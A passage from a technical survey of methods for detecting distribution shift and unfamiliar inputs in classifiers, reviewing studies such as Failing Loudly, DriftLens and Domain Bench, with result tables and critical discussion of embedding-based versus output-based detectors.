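| Data set | Training classes | Effective rank | Effective rank ÷ classes | Share of variance within classes | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 6 | 5.2 | 0.86 | 0.9% | 46,650 |
| Fashion products | 7 | 6.2 | 0.88 | 2.8% | 31,500 |
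| Food | 67 | 65.3 | 0.97 | 2.0% | 50,250 |
| Kidney tissue | 5 | 5.3 | 1.06 | 7.2% | 108,060 |
| Yoga poses | 4 | 4.5 | 1.13 | 65.1% | 2,307 |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 7 | 8.1 | 1.15 | 6.5% | 14,625 |
| Garbage | 6 | 79.0 | 13.2 | 77.2% | 2,310 |
| Rock | 5 | 307.9 | 61.6 | 89.5% | 1,245 |

On six of the eight, the effective rank is close to the number of classes, although there are 2,048 dimensions. The effective rank fell during fine-tuning even when Yang and colleagues started from DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder trained on very varied images.

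They attribute the high ranks of Rock and Garbage to the variety of images within each class. But these two data sets, along with Yoga, also have by far the fewest training images. With 300 passes through the data in batches of 256, the Rock network took about 1,500 training steps and the colon network about 55,000. The Rock network may not have trained long enough to collapse, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations. For Yoga, the effective rank is near the class count, but 65% of the variance lies within classes. An effective rank near the class count therefore does not guarantee that the class averages account for the variance.

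The figures probably also overstate the collapse on new images. The food model classifies only 53% of test images correctly. Even if test images clustered around the average of their predicted class, the 47% that it misclassifies would put far more than 2% of the variance within the true classes, so the 2% must describe training images. A shift detector should compare images that the model did not train on, and the embeddings of those images scatter more.

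### What the bounds on OOD scores prove

Yang and colleagues also derive bounds on how far a score can move when an unfamiliar image arrives. They use the Wasserstein distance, which for two sets of scores is the average amount by which one must move the scores in one set to turn it into the other. For the nearest-neighbour score, their bound on the distance between familiar and unfamiliar scores is at most

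ε + 4τ².

Here ε is the difference between familiar and unfamiliar embeddings inside the class subspace, and τ² is a cap on their average squared length outside it. For scores computed from the logits, such as energy and maximum softmax probability, the bound is

‖*W*‖ε + *L*ητ,

where *W* is the weight matrix of the last layer, η is the most that this layer amplifies anything outside the class subspace, and *L* is at most 1 for energy and 2 for softmax probability. After neural collapse η is close to zero, so logits hardly respond to what happens outside the subspace even when the embedding does.

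Yang and colleagues point out that both bounds become vacuous when ε or τ is large. They describe the bounds as a diagnostic for why scores fail and do not claim that the bounds are tight. For the Mahalanobis distance, which magnifies directions with little variance, the corresponding bound is on the order of τ²/λ, where λ is a small constant that detectors add to the variances for numerical stability. This bound also becomes vacuous when λ is small enough.

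A more basic problem is that a small gap between scores can still be easy to detect. Suppose collapse is complete, so every familiar embedding sits on a class average, and each unfamiliar one lies 0.1 away from a class average, at right angles to the class subspace. The nearest-neighbour distance is 0 for familiar images and 0.1 for unfamiliar ones, so a threshold of 0.05 separates them perfectly. (The stated bound is 0.04 here, which is too small because its 4τ² term comes from a lemma about squared distances. The proof for plain distances gives a term that grows with τ, not τ².) Total variation distance limits the power of every test, but the Wasserstein distance does not, because it depends on the scale of the scores.

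Collapse of the familiar images therefore does not harm a detector if unfamiliar images stray farther from the class subspace than familiar ones do. Yang and colleagues measured this on five versions of each data set, holding out different classes each time. In 38 of the 40 cases, unfamiliar images had more energy (squared length) outside the subspace on average than familiar ones. So in most cases training suppressed the signal without erasing it. A higher average rules out complete collapse of every unfamiliar image into the class subspace, but it does not show how well the two groups separate.

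### Faint directions that detect well

Kamoi and Kobayashi (*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, 2020) tested whether the directions a classifier hardly uses can reveal unfamiliar images. They ranked the 512 principal components of a CIFAR-10 ResNet's embeddings by variance. A new classifier that used only the first nine components was right on 94.1% of images, as accurate as one that used all 512. With only components 10 to 512, accuracy fell to 20.5%, compared with 10% for guessing.

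They then scored photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar inputs. The Mahalanobis distance over all components reached an AUROC of 93.92%. Components 10 to 512 alone reached 94.05%, and the first nine only 88.09%. Ignoring the classes and measuring distance from a single overall average also gave 93.92%. Nearly everything that helped the detector was in the components that the classifier did not need. The result may not hold for a narrow medical data set, because CIFAR-10 has varied classes and Yang and colleagues argue that collapse is mild in such data.

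The rescaling in the Mahalanobis distance explains this result. If a component normally has a standard deviation of 0.01, an unfamiliar image that moves it by 0.05 adds 0.0025 to the ordinary squared distance but 25 to the squared Mahalanobis distance, which divides by the variance.

The difference can determine whether a batch detector's test has any power. Suppose the familiar embeddings have a total variance of 1, spread evenly over five class directions, and a shift moves every new image by 0.05 in that faint sixth direction. With 500 images in each batch, the squared distance between the two batch averages would be about 0.004 by chance alone, with a standard deviation of about 0.0025. The shift adds only 0.0025, so a test on this distance would often miss it. MMD with a kernel scaled to the typical distance between embeddings has much the same weakness. A KS test on the faint coordinate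 alone would need only a handful of images, because the shift is five standard deviations in that direction.

Rescaling every direction by its variance solves this problem in principle, but it requires good estimates of small variances. A reference set of 500 images can vary in at most 499 directions of a 2,048-dimensional embedding, so the added constant λ determines how much weight the other directions get. Compressing the embeddings with principal component analysis first makes the problem worse if it keeps only the directions with the most variance, because Kamoi and Kobayashi found those least useful for detection.

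### Reading unused features back out

Training a simple classifier, or decoder, to predict a feature from an embedding tests more directly whether the embedding contains that feature. Hermann and Lampinen did this with images of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 networks to recognize one of these attributes, froze the networks, and fitted linear decoders for all three attributes.

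Even untrained networks kept a lot of information about their inputs. In a related data set, where many small copies of one letter form a large letter, decoders on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet identified the large letter and the small letter each more than 60% of the time, against 4.3% for guessing. Training made the target attribute easier to decode and the irrelevant ones harder, but decoding of the irrelevant ones stayed above chance. In AlexNet, they became progressively harder to decode towards the output. A network that had reached the information-bottleneck minimum would have kept no information about the irrelevant attributes.

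The most relevant result for shortcuts comes from networks trained on images where two attributes both predicted the label perfectly. After training, colour was always much easier to decode than shape, and shape was always much easier to decode than texture. In some layers of AlexNet, the harder-to-decode attribute was even harder to decode than before training. When only one attribute predicted the label perfectly, the network's encoding of the other stayed roughly constant until the correlation between them became quite high.

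Hermann and Lampinen also report cases in which an easy feature suppressed a harder one that predicted the label better. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) used similar images of shapes, textures and colours, and found that representations also depend on how complex a feature is and when the network learns it.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, are more optimistic about core features. They first used Waterbirds, a data set of land and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. When 95% of the training birds had a matching background, the model's accuracy was 73.8% on the hardest combination of bird and background and 93.7% on plain grey backgrounds. When every training bird had a matching background, the figures were 38.4% and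 94.0%. The network could recognize the birds in both cases, but it gave the background too much weight when there was one.

The network had started from ImageNet weights, however, and ImageNet includes many kinds of bird. So Kirichenko and colleagues also trained smaller networks from scratch on two-part images. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which served as an easy shortcut. The bottom half showed the core feature, which was a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a photograph of a car or truck. When the top half matched the label in every training image, the network ignored the bottom half and got every image wrong in the hardest group, where the halves disagreed. A linear decoder on its embeddings could still tell 7 from 9 and coat from dress with high accuracy, but it did worse with cars and trucks. When the shortcut matched the label in only 99% or 95% of training images, the decoders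 came close to the best possible accuracy for all three core features.

Last-layer retraining uses this surviving information. It keeps the rest of the network fixed and fits a new last layer on a small set of labeled images in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Kirichenko and colleagues found that this matched or outperformed far more complex methods on standard benchmarks. On medical images, however, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that retraining can raise accuracy for the worst-served group, but the model remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

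A network thus seems to lose a core feature completely only when a shortcut is almost perfectly reliable in training and the core feature is much harder to learn. If a scanner mark agreed with the diagnosis in 95% of images, the embedding would probably still contain signs of disease. But the decoders used labeled examples to learn which direction to read. A detector has no such labels, and if it gives most weight to the directions with the most variance, it can miss a feature that a decoder reads almost perfectly.

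Results on Waterbirds also suggest that outputs sometimes carry more information about a shift than the scanner example implies. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the model's logits were close to the sum of one contribution from the bird and one from the background. When the bird and background point to different classes, these contributions partly cancel and the model becomes less confident, so an output-based detector may be able to detect the broken correlation. The outputs of the networks that ignored the bottom half of the image contain no such signal.

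### Different images with the same outputs

Other researchers instead search for different inputs that a network processes as equivalent. *MAME*, a paper on finding such inputs with human feedback, calls them metamers and defines them as stimuli that differ physically but that a person or a model processes as equivalent. A detector that reuses a model's representations is blind to differences between that model's metamers.

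In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built an invertible network whose final layer has as many numbers as the input. The classifier uses only the logits, one per class, and ignores the rest. The network can therefore generate different inputs with exactly the same logits.

1. Run two images, *A* and *B*, through the network.
2. Combine the logits of *A* with the unused numbers of *B*.
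3. Run the network backwards to obtain a new image.

The new image looks like *B* but has exactly the logits of *A*. On ImageNet, Jacobsen and colleagues could combine almost any image content with any set of 1,000 logits. Their network was about as accurate as standard ones, with an error rate of 29.5%, compared with 28.7% for VGG19 and 30.4% for ResNet-18. For an ordinary ResNet-152, they also adjusted one image step by step until its logits nearly matched those of another.

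A simpler experiment shows that high accuracy does not prevent this. Jacobsen and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a point in 100 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 10. The network reached 100% accuracy, yet they could move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction. A second classifier, trained on the numbers that the first one did not use, did not make the same mistake.

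These results are strong evidence that logits can fail to reflect large changes, but much weaker evidence that embeddings can. An invertible network loses no information before its final step, so a detector that used all of its final numbers would still detect the change. The constructed images also do not show how often such pairs occur in natural data. The images would follow the natural distribution if the logits and the unused numbers were independent, but real images do not guarantee this.

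Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the problem to cross-entropy, which does not push a network to use every feature that bears on the label once a few are enough. They propose a loss that also trains a second classifier to predict the label from the unused numbers, and trains the network so that this classifier fails. If this works perfectly, the logits hold all the label information in the training data. They prove that the logits then keep the same amount of label information under a shift if, among other conditions, the shift does not make the unused numbers more informative about the label.

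To make classifiers safer, developers often train them to ignore tiny, deliberately misleading changes to an image, but this may enlarge the blind spot. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) found that classifiers trained this way were more vulnerable than ordinary ones to changes that alter an image's true label but not the classifier's prediction.

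Human vision has metamers too. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) used metamers to compare human vision with neural networks and found that the two have different invariances. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a change obvious to a radiologist will also be obvious in its model's outputs.

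### Networks that preserve distances

One remedy for feature collapse is to train the model so that different inputs must have different embeddings. A network *f* is bi-Lipschitz if there are positive constants *m* and *M* such that, for every pair of inputs,

*m*‖*x* − *x*′‖ ≤ ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)‖ ≤ *M*‖*x* − *x*′‖.

The lower limit prevents distant inputs from landing on the same embedding, and the upper limit prevents tiny changes in the input from causing large jumps in the embedding. Van Amersfoort and colleagues describe three ways to approach this property. A gradient penalty discourages the network from responding too weakly or too strongly, but it is hard to tune. Reversible networks can guarantee the property but use considerably more memory. They prefer the third method, which combines residual connections with spectral normalization, a cap on how much each layer can stretch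 its input.

A residual layer computes *x* + *g*(*x*). If *g* changes by at most *c* times the change in *x*, with *c* below 1, the layer keeps at least a fraction 1 − *c* of the distance between any two inputs. This guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With *c* = 0.5, twelve layers are guaranteed to keep only 1/4,096 of the original distance. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that batch normalization, a standard component that rescales activations, can stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12, so they limited its stretching too.

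Models trained on CIFAR-10 were tested on recognizing house numbers as unfamiliar, with and without the distance constraint. With one Gaussian-process method, AUROC was 0.498 without the constraint, no better than guessing, and 0.959 with it. With another, it rose from 0.876 to 0.958. But the unconstrained models used the VGG-19 architecture and the constrained ones a wide residual network, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the constraint.

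Preserving distances also does not help if the predictor on top uses them poorly. SNGP, an earlier method, combines the same kind of constrained network with an approximate Gaussian process built from a fixed number of random features. Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested it on a one-dimensional problem with a gap in the training data. SNGP was suitably uncertain inside the gap when trained on 1,000 points, but with a million it was as confident there as where it had data. Their method, DUE, uses a different approximation and stayed uncertain in both cases. On CIFAR-10 it ran 3% slower than an ordinary softmax model.

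The distance constraint's lower limit cannot hold for all pairs of inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers and the embedding in these experiments has 640, and no continuous function can map every possible image to a different point in so many fewer dimensions. Van Amersfoort and colleagues aim only to preserve distances approximately.

The constraint also treats all pixels alike. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, a white border ten pixels wide covers 8,560 pixels, and a 20 by 20 scanner mark covers 400. If every affected pixel changes by the same amount, the border moves the input more than four times as far as the mark, so the constraint guarantees a minimum change in the embedding that is larger by the same factor. The guaranteed change is smaller still for a sign of disease that covers only a few pixels.

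## Experiments with artificial shifts in batches of data

The best evidence for reusing a monitored model comes from *Failing Loudly*, in which Rabanser and colleagues altered images in known ways and ran statistical tests on eight representations. Overall, tests on a classifier's own softmax outputs detected more of the shifts than tests on raw pixels or any other representation.

### Eight representations of the same images

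Rabanser and colleagues used MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each data set they trained a ResNet-18 classifier, then compared untouched validation images with test images to which they had applied one of ten shifts:

- Gaussian noise on the pixels, with a standard deviation of 1, 10 or 100;
- random rotation, sideways movement and zoom, at three strengths;
- adversarial changes, which alter the pixels slightly in whatever way most misleads the classifier;
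- removal of images from one class;
- medium rotation, movement and zoom combined with that removal;
- images from a single class only, some of them rotated, moved and zoomed.

They varied the proportion of images affected (10%, 50% or 100%) and the batch size (10 to 10,000 images), and repeated each test on five random splits of the data. They ran MMD only on batches of up to 1,000 images, because the computation it needs grows quickly with batch size. Each figure in the table is the share of shifts detected in 300 tests (ten shifts, three proportions, two data sets and five splits).

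| Representation | KS, 100 images | KS, 1,000 | KS, 10,000 | MMD, 100 | MMD, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax outputs | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Raw pixels | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Untrained autoencoder | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Trained autoencoder | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| Principal components | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Random projection | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
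| Predicted class (chi-squared test) | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.57 | – | – |
| Domain classifier (binomial test) | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 | – | – |

KS tests detected the most shifts at every batch size when they were run on softmax outputs. With 50 images, they detected 47% of the shifts, a rate that KS tests on raw pixels reached only with 500. This was partly because the Bonferroni correction was much stricter for pixels. The advantage of softmax outputs shrank as batches grew, and at 10,000 images they beat an autoencoder with random weights by 2 percentage points, or about six tests in 300.

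With MMD, the untrained autoencoder did best at 1,000 images and softmax outputs did worst. This may be because a confident classifier's probabilities can change by a large factor while the softmax vector barely moves. Suppose a shift lowers the top probability from 0.999 to 0.99 on every image. The probability of each other class rises from about 0.0001 to 0.001, so a KS test on any one class measures a gap of about 0.9. But the vector moves by less than 0.01, which hardly affects a kernel scaled to the typical distance between images of different classes.

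None of the eight representations was the classifier's embedding. The results therefore support output-based detectors, and say little about embedding-based ones.

### Shifts that the outputs missed

The figure of 0.70 is an average over ten different shifts. With 1,000 images, the detector using softmax outputs caught 97% of the strongest rotations but only 10% of the shifts with the faintest noise, and using 10,000 images did not raise the 10%. That 10% is three alarms in 30 tests, and a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise three or more about 19% of the time with no shift. The faintest noise has a standard deviation of 1. If pixels run from 0 to 255, as they usually do, such noise is invisible to people and probably harmless to the classifier, so the missed alarms may not matter.

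The results for removing images from one class are more surprising. This is pure label shift, for which BBSD has its guarantee, yet softmax outputs revealed only 40% of these shifts at 1,000 images and 70% at 10,000. The guarantee is only that the outputs change, and the change can be small. For example, removing a tenth of one class out of ten equal classes lowers its share only from 10% to 9.1%.

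Softmax outputs did especially well on adversarial changes, revealing 83% of them at 1,000 images, against 40% for the untrained autoencoder with MMD. This test favors softmax outputs because an adversarial change is designed to alter the classifier's output. With all shifts included, softmax outputs with KS tests score 0.70 and the untrained autoencoder with MMD scores 0.61. Without the adversarial shift, the scores are 0.69 and 0.64. The overall ranking therefore depends in part on which shifts the experimenters chose to include.

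### A detectable shift that did no harm

COIL-100 contains photographs of 100 objects, each taken from many angles. Rabanser and colleagues used views between 0° and 175° as the old data and views between 180° and 355° as the new. Their tests detected a shift between the two sets, but detected none when the researchers shuffled the angles. The classifier was equally accurate on both sets of views, however, so a team that retrained its model in response to the detected shift would have wasted its effort.

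They found a similar case in MNIST itself. The sixes in the training set lean slightly more to the right than those in the test set. A KS test on raw pixels gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the Bonferroni threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, although the two sets were supposed to be a random split. This difference did not harm the classifier either.

Rabanser and colleagues propose using a few labels to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. A person labels the new images that a domain classifier is most confident are new, and the team compares those labels with the monitored model's predictions. In the paper's experiments, this required labels for between 0.1% and 1% of the images.

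The check could also help with a blind spot, because the domain classifier works on the images themselves. In the scanner example, the images most typical of the new data are those where the scanner mark doesn't match the sign of pneumonia. They make up 5% of the old images and half of the new ones, and the model gets all of them wrong. But a domain classifier would first have to learn to detect this mismatch, and in the experiments domain classifiers did badly with 100 images or fewer.

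### Why the injected shifts could not test the caveat

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledged that hidden shifts are trivial to construct but guessed that they would almost never occur without an adversary. They described their approach as empirically motivated and did not offer it as a defence against worst-case attacks.

The experiment could not show whether that guess was right. Estimating how often hidden shifts occur requires a sample of shifts from real deployments, but the experimenters designed nearly all of the shifts in this experiment themselves. The natural comparisons, such as MNIST against handwritten digits from another collection, are too few to estimate a rate.

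The injected shifts were also unlikely to escape detection. Rotation and heavy noise distort the strokes and edges that the classifier uses, and removing a class changes how often the classifier predicts it. No shift broke a correlation between a core feature and a shortcut while leaving the frequency of each unchanged, as happens in the scanner example. Even the adversarial changes were designed to alter individual predictions, while an attacker who wanted to evade the detector would try to keep the distribution of predictions the same.

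When the detector missed a shift, the result was ambiguous, since the shift might have been hidden or merely small. NeurIPS published the paper by Rabanser and colleagues, but its reviewers' main objection was instead that the paper lacked a comparison with methods not based on two-sample tests. Roschewitz and colleagues later tested the guess more directly on medical images.

### Tables of data instead of images

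On tabular data, detectors that use the raw inputs do much better than those that use the model's probabilities. *Ensembling Shift Detectors* (Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt, 2021) compared detectors on 21 classification data sets, most with fewer than 50 columns. The monitored model was a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees. At 1,000 rows, the average accuracy was 0.69 for KS tests on the raw columns, 0.66 for a domain classifier, and 0.54 for KS tests on the model's probabilities.

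The next table gives the detection rate at 1,000 rows for several kinds of shift. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt counted a shift as detected when the average p-value over five runs fell below the threshold, so these figures are not directly comparable with those for images.

| Change to the data | Model's probabilities | Raw columns | Domain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove part of the largest class | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
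| Keep only one small class | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Add slight Gaussian noise | 0.74 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Drop most rows with low feature values | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Keep the rows closest to the smallest class | 0.44 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Replace half the rows with blends of existing ones | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The model's probabilities did better than the raw columns on the first two rows, which are label shifts, as BBSD's design would predict. They did much worse on the last three, which imitate biased selection of data, as happens when a survey reaches too few people without internet access. However, the paper's comparison measures detection rather than loss of accuracy, so some of the extra alarms on raw columns may have been about changes that did not hurt the model.

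With few columns, the Bonferroni correction only slightly weakens tests on raw inputs. Each column also usually has a meaning, unlike a single pixel. Compressing the columns with principal component analysis lowered detection of slight noise from 0.96 to 0.24. This fits what Kamoi and Kobayashi found in image embeddings. Noise of equal strength on every column adds the same variance in all directions, so it is hardest to notice in the high-variance directions that the compression keeps. But principal components needed less data than any other representation to detect shifts that kept the rows closest to the smallest class.

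Because the two approaches miss different shifts, Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt combined them in a detector that tests both the raw columns and the model's probabilities. For each data set, they also compared random splits of the old data 100 times and adjusted the alarm threshold so that 5% of these comparisons raised an alarm. With two classes, the two probabilities always sum to one, so the second KS test repeats the first and the Bonferroni correction halves the threshold unnecessarily. On such data sets, the adjusted threshold averaged 0.089 instead of 0.025. The combined detector's accuracy was 0.75 at 1,000 rows and 0.83 at 2,000 rows, compared with 0.75 for raw columns alone at 2,000 rows.

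They also made the random forest worse by replacing some of its predictions with random ones, which reduced the power of the test on its probabilities. The pneumonia model used earlier to explain BBSD shows why. When the disease rises from 10% to 30% of patients, the share of patients the model labels positive rises by 17.6 percentage points. If half of its answers were random, the rise would be 8.8 points, and a test would need roughly four times as many patients to detect it. BBSD's guarantee still holds for the worse model, but in practice the test is more likely to miss a shift.

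### Detectors built to ignore harmless drift

A monitor that responds to every change in the inputs soon becomes a nuisance, so some researchers restrict what their detectors respond to. Castellani and Schmitt (2021), in *Task-Sensitive Concept Drift Detector with Constraint Embedding*, use labels only while training the initial model. Their detector is meant to raise an alarm only when drift affects classification. They report reliable detection on nine benchmark data sets and better results than existing unsupervised detectors.

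Margin-based monitoring has the same aim. It counts the inputs close to the classifier's decision boundary, where the classifier is least certain. A harmless white border does not change the count, while a rise suggests that the classifier is receiving inputs it cannot easily separate. But the model's own scores define the boundary, so this detector has the same blind spot as the model. In the scanner example, the model stays 95% confident about every image, so no image is near the boundary and the count stays at zero while accuracy falls to 50%.

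A detector can also test feature attributions, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) compares this approach with tests on inputs and on predictions. Attributions can reveal changes that cancel out in the prediction. For example, if a change in one feature raises a risk score by 0.1 and a change in another lowers it by 0.1, the score stays the same but both attributions move. However, a feature that the model ignores should have an attribution of zero on every input, so the test would miss a change in it.

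### Newer benchmarks with embeddings

Recent work on images and text often uses the monitored model's embeddings instead of its softmax outputs. *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection from Deep Learning Representations in Real-time* (Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues, 2024) describes DriftLens, a detector that works in four steps.

1. Compute the embeddings of a window of new inputs and compress them with principal component analysis.
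2. Describe them by their average and covariance, once for the whole window and once for each predicted class.
3. Measure the distance between these descriptions and the same descriptions of the historical data.
4. Raise an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold set on windows without drift.

DriftLens beat four other detectors in 15 of 17 cases across text, images and audio. But all five detectors used the same model's embeddings, so the results only compare ways of testing those embeddings for drift. They don't show how the embeddings compare with raw inputs or an independent encoder.

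Part of DriftLens's lead probably comes from how it sets its threshold. One case used a classifier that predicts gender from photographs of faces. On windows of 1,000 photographs without drift, KS raised a false alarm every time, MMD 85% of the time, and DriftLens never. KS and MMD compared new photographs with the classifier's training images, a known cause of false alarms. DriftLens also took its reference from training images, but it set its threshold on held-out images, which allowed for the difference between training images and new ones.

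Another of the 17 cases resembles the scanner example. Greco and colleagues trained a language model to predict occupations from biographies in which every nurse was a woman and everyone in five other occupations was a man. They then mixed in biographies of male nurses and of women in the other five occupations. When the added biographies made up 10% of a window of 500, DriftLens raised an alarm every time, MMD 94% of the time and KS tests 70%.

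This is encouraging for embedding-based detectors, but the shift was not hidden. If the added biographies were spread over all six occupations, most were of women, whereas most of the originals were of men, so a detector that registered only gender could have detected the shift. The model also had to learn more than gender, since gender could not help it tell a physician from an attorney.

Almansour and Tonguz tested detectors on a natural shift by training classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and applying them to others. On one of the other collections, a ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. A Cramér-von Mises test, which is similar to the KS test but adds up the gaps between two distributions across their whole range, consistently detected the shift in the model's embeddings with windows as small as 16 images. A test based on the Hellinger distance often missed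 it unless the windows were larger. All the batch detectors again used the monitored model's embeddings, so the study shows that these can reveal a damaging natural shift, but not whether another encoder would have done better.

When researchers vary the representation, the best choice depends on the shift, and no single order takes the place of the 2019 ranking. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* compares three representations, none of them taken from a monitored classifier:

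- general-purpose embeddings;
- features from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each embedding as a long list of features with only a few active at a time;
- answers to yes-or-no questions that a language model proposes as it watches the data.

In one experiment, the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%, and the detector built on the language model's questions about ambiance was the fastest. When yellow bills became more common in a set of bird photographs, a combination of questions and embeddings came first and the questions alone came second. The third experiment used AI-drafted clinical notes from the 60 days before and after a software update that changed their structure and length. The embeddings and the combination both beat the questions alone on these notes. A broad change like this moves many parts of an embedding at once, while a question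 that isolates a narrow change makes it easier to detect.

One detector in the restaurant experiment was slow to detect the shift even though it was built to track the right feature, ambiance, using a fixed direction in embedding space derived from sample texts on that topic.

A representation from outside the model can also reflect how harmful a shift is. *TabMF* (2026) describes encoders that turn a whole table into a single vector. Across nine tasks, the rank correlation between the distance between old and new data and the published loss of accuracy was 0.93 for one version of the encoder and 0.92 for another. The best alternative method reached 0.85, but because there were only nine tasks, the paper does not claim its encoders are better.

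## Experiments on single unfamiliar inputs

The batch experiments rarely compared a model's outputs, its embeddings and an independent encoder on the same images. OOD detection experiments do make this comparison, although they score one image at a time. In some, a classifier for one kind of image receives a completely different kind, such as a photograph sent to a model for tissue slides. In others, the unfamiliar image shares a shortcut feature with the training images, such as the background. Embedding scores generally beat output scores by a wide margin when everything about the image is new, and by much less when the image shares the shortcut.

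### Classifiers for one kind of image

Yang and colleagues introduced the benchmark Domain Bench in *Domain Feature Collapse*. It has 11 data sets, each with one kind of image: butterflies, playing cards, colon tissue, satellite images, clothing, food, garbage, plant leaves, rocks, kidney tissue and yoga poses. For each data set, they withheld a random third of the classes and trained classifiers on the rest. They did this with five random choices of classes.

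Each classifier then received two kinds of unfamiliar image. The first kind came from the withheld classes. These images looked like the training images but showed something new, for example a river when the training images showed only housing and industry. The second kind came from entirely different domains: handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, everyday photographs and chest X-rays.

The table gives the FPR@95 for a ResNet-50 that started from ImageNet weights, for DINOv2 without further training, and for a combination of the two. FPR@95 is again the share of familiar images that raise a false alarm, so lower is better and a useless score would get 95%. The averages cover ten data sets, because Yang and colleagues left out Rock as an outlier.

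| Score | Withheld classes | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (outputs) | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| Energy (outputs) | 65.3% | 41.4% |
| Nearest neighbour (embeddings) | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance (embeddings) | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| Nearest neighbour in frozen DINOv2 | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| DINOv2 filter, then nearest neighbour in embeddings | 64.3% | 2.5% |
| DINOv2 filter, then Mahalanobis distance in embeddings | 60.0% | 11.8% |

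On images from other domains, the Mahalanobis distance gave fewer than half as many false alarms as softmax confidence. The two were about equally poor at detecting withheld classes, with AUROCs of 78.3% for softmax confidence, which uses the ResNet-50's outputs, and 78.4% for the Mahalanobis distance, which uses its embeddings.

The satellite classifier's softmax confidence was worse at detecting images from other domains (49.8% FPR@95) than withheld land types (41.3%). A person, by contrast, would find a handwritten digit among satellite images much more quickly than an unfamiliar type of land.

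Frozen DINOv2 had the opposite weakness. It almost never confused one domain with another, but was worse than the ResNet-50 at detecting a new class within a domain. DINOv2 has learned to represent images in general, and images of a new tissue type still resemble those of the known types.

Comparing DINOv2 before and after fine-tuning gives the clearest evidence that training on the task causes the weakness. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned DINOv2 on each data set and applied the same nearest-neighbour score. Fine-tuning raised the FPR@95 on other domains from 0.9% to 25.4% and lowered it on withheld classes from 79.7% to 61.9%. The architecture, initial weights and type of score were the same, so the difference must come from how fine-tuning changed the embeddings.

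Training with a different loss didn't prevent the problem. Supervised contrastive learning pulls the embeddings of images from the same class together and pushes those from different classes apart. Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 this way, and its FPR@95 on other domains with the nearest-neighbour score was 32.9%, compared with 25.8% for ordinary training.

### The colon tissue classifier

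The averages do not show the large differences between types of unfamiliar image. The next table gives FPR@95 for the ResNet-50 trained on colon tissue, with frozen DINOv2 in the last column.

| Unfamiliar images | Softmax confidence | Energy | Nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis | Frozen DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld types of tissue | 59.1% | 61.0% | 40.0% | 40.8% | 67.4% |
| Chest X-rays | 3.3% | 3.1% | 12.4% | 16.7% | 0.1% |
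| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 38.2% | 41.1% | 26.7% | 27.7% | 0.0% |
| House numbers | 63.5% | 77.4% | 16.0% | 15.6% | 0.1% |
| Everyday photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.8% | 89.1% | 11.9% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| Scenes | 36.9% | 75.5% | 4.3% | 6.1% | 0.0% |
| Textures | 96.1% | 98.5% | 17.8% | 13.2% | 0.0% |

The abstract of *Domain Feature Collapse* gives an FPR@95 of 53% for medical-image models on MNIST. In the results, however, softmax confidence has an average FPR@95 of 53.0% over all eight collections from other domains, but 38.2% on MNIST.

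On textures, both output scores were slightly worse than guessing at this threshold. This may be because colon tissue itself looks like a texture, so pictures of fabric or bark activate the features the classifier uses to tell tissues apart. The embeddings still separated most textures from the tissue.

Embeddings lost their advantage on chest X-rays, where softmax confidence wrongly flagged 3.3% of tissue images and the Mahalanobis distance wrongly flagged 16.7%. An output score can do well when an unfamiliar image leaves the classifier undecided, but that depends on where the image falls relative to the boundaries between classes. ReAct, another output score, caps unusually large activations before computing the logits and had an FPR@95 of 41.0% on the same X-rays.

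Results also differed greatly between starting networks. After fine-tuning on colon tissue, DINOv2 had an average FPR@95 on other domains of 11.4% with softmax confidence and 0.3% with the Mahalanobis distance, compared with 53.0% and 12.5% for the ResNet-50. Training on a single domain therefore need not make other domains hard to detect. The experiment does not show why DINOv2 did better, because the two networks differ in architecture and pretraining, and DINOv2 also received larger images (224 pixels across instead of 64).

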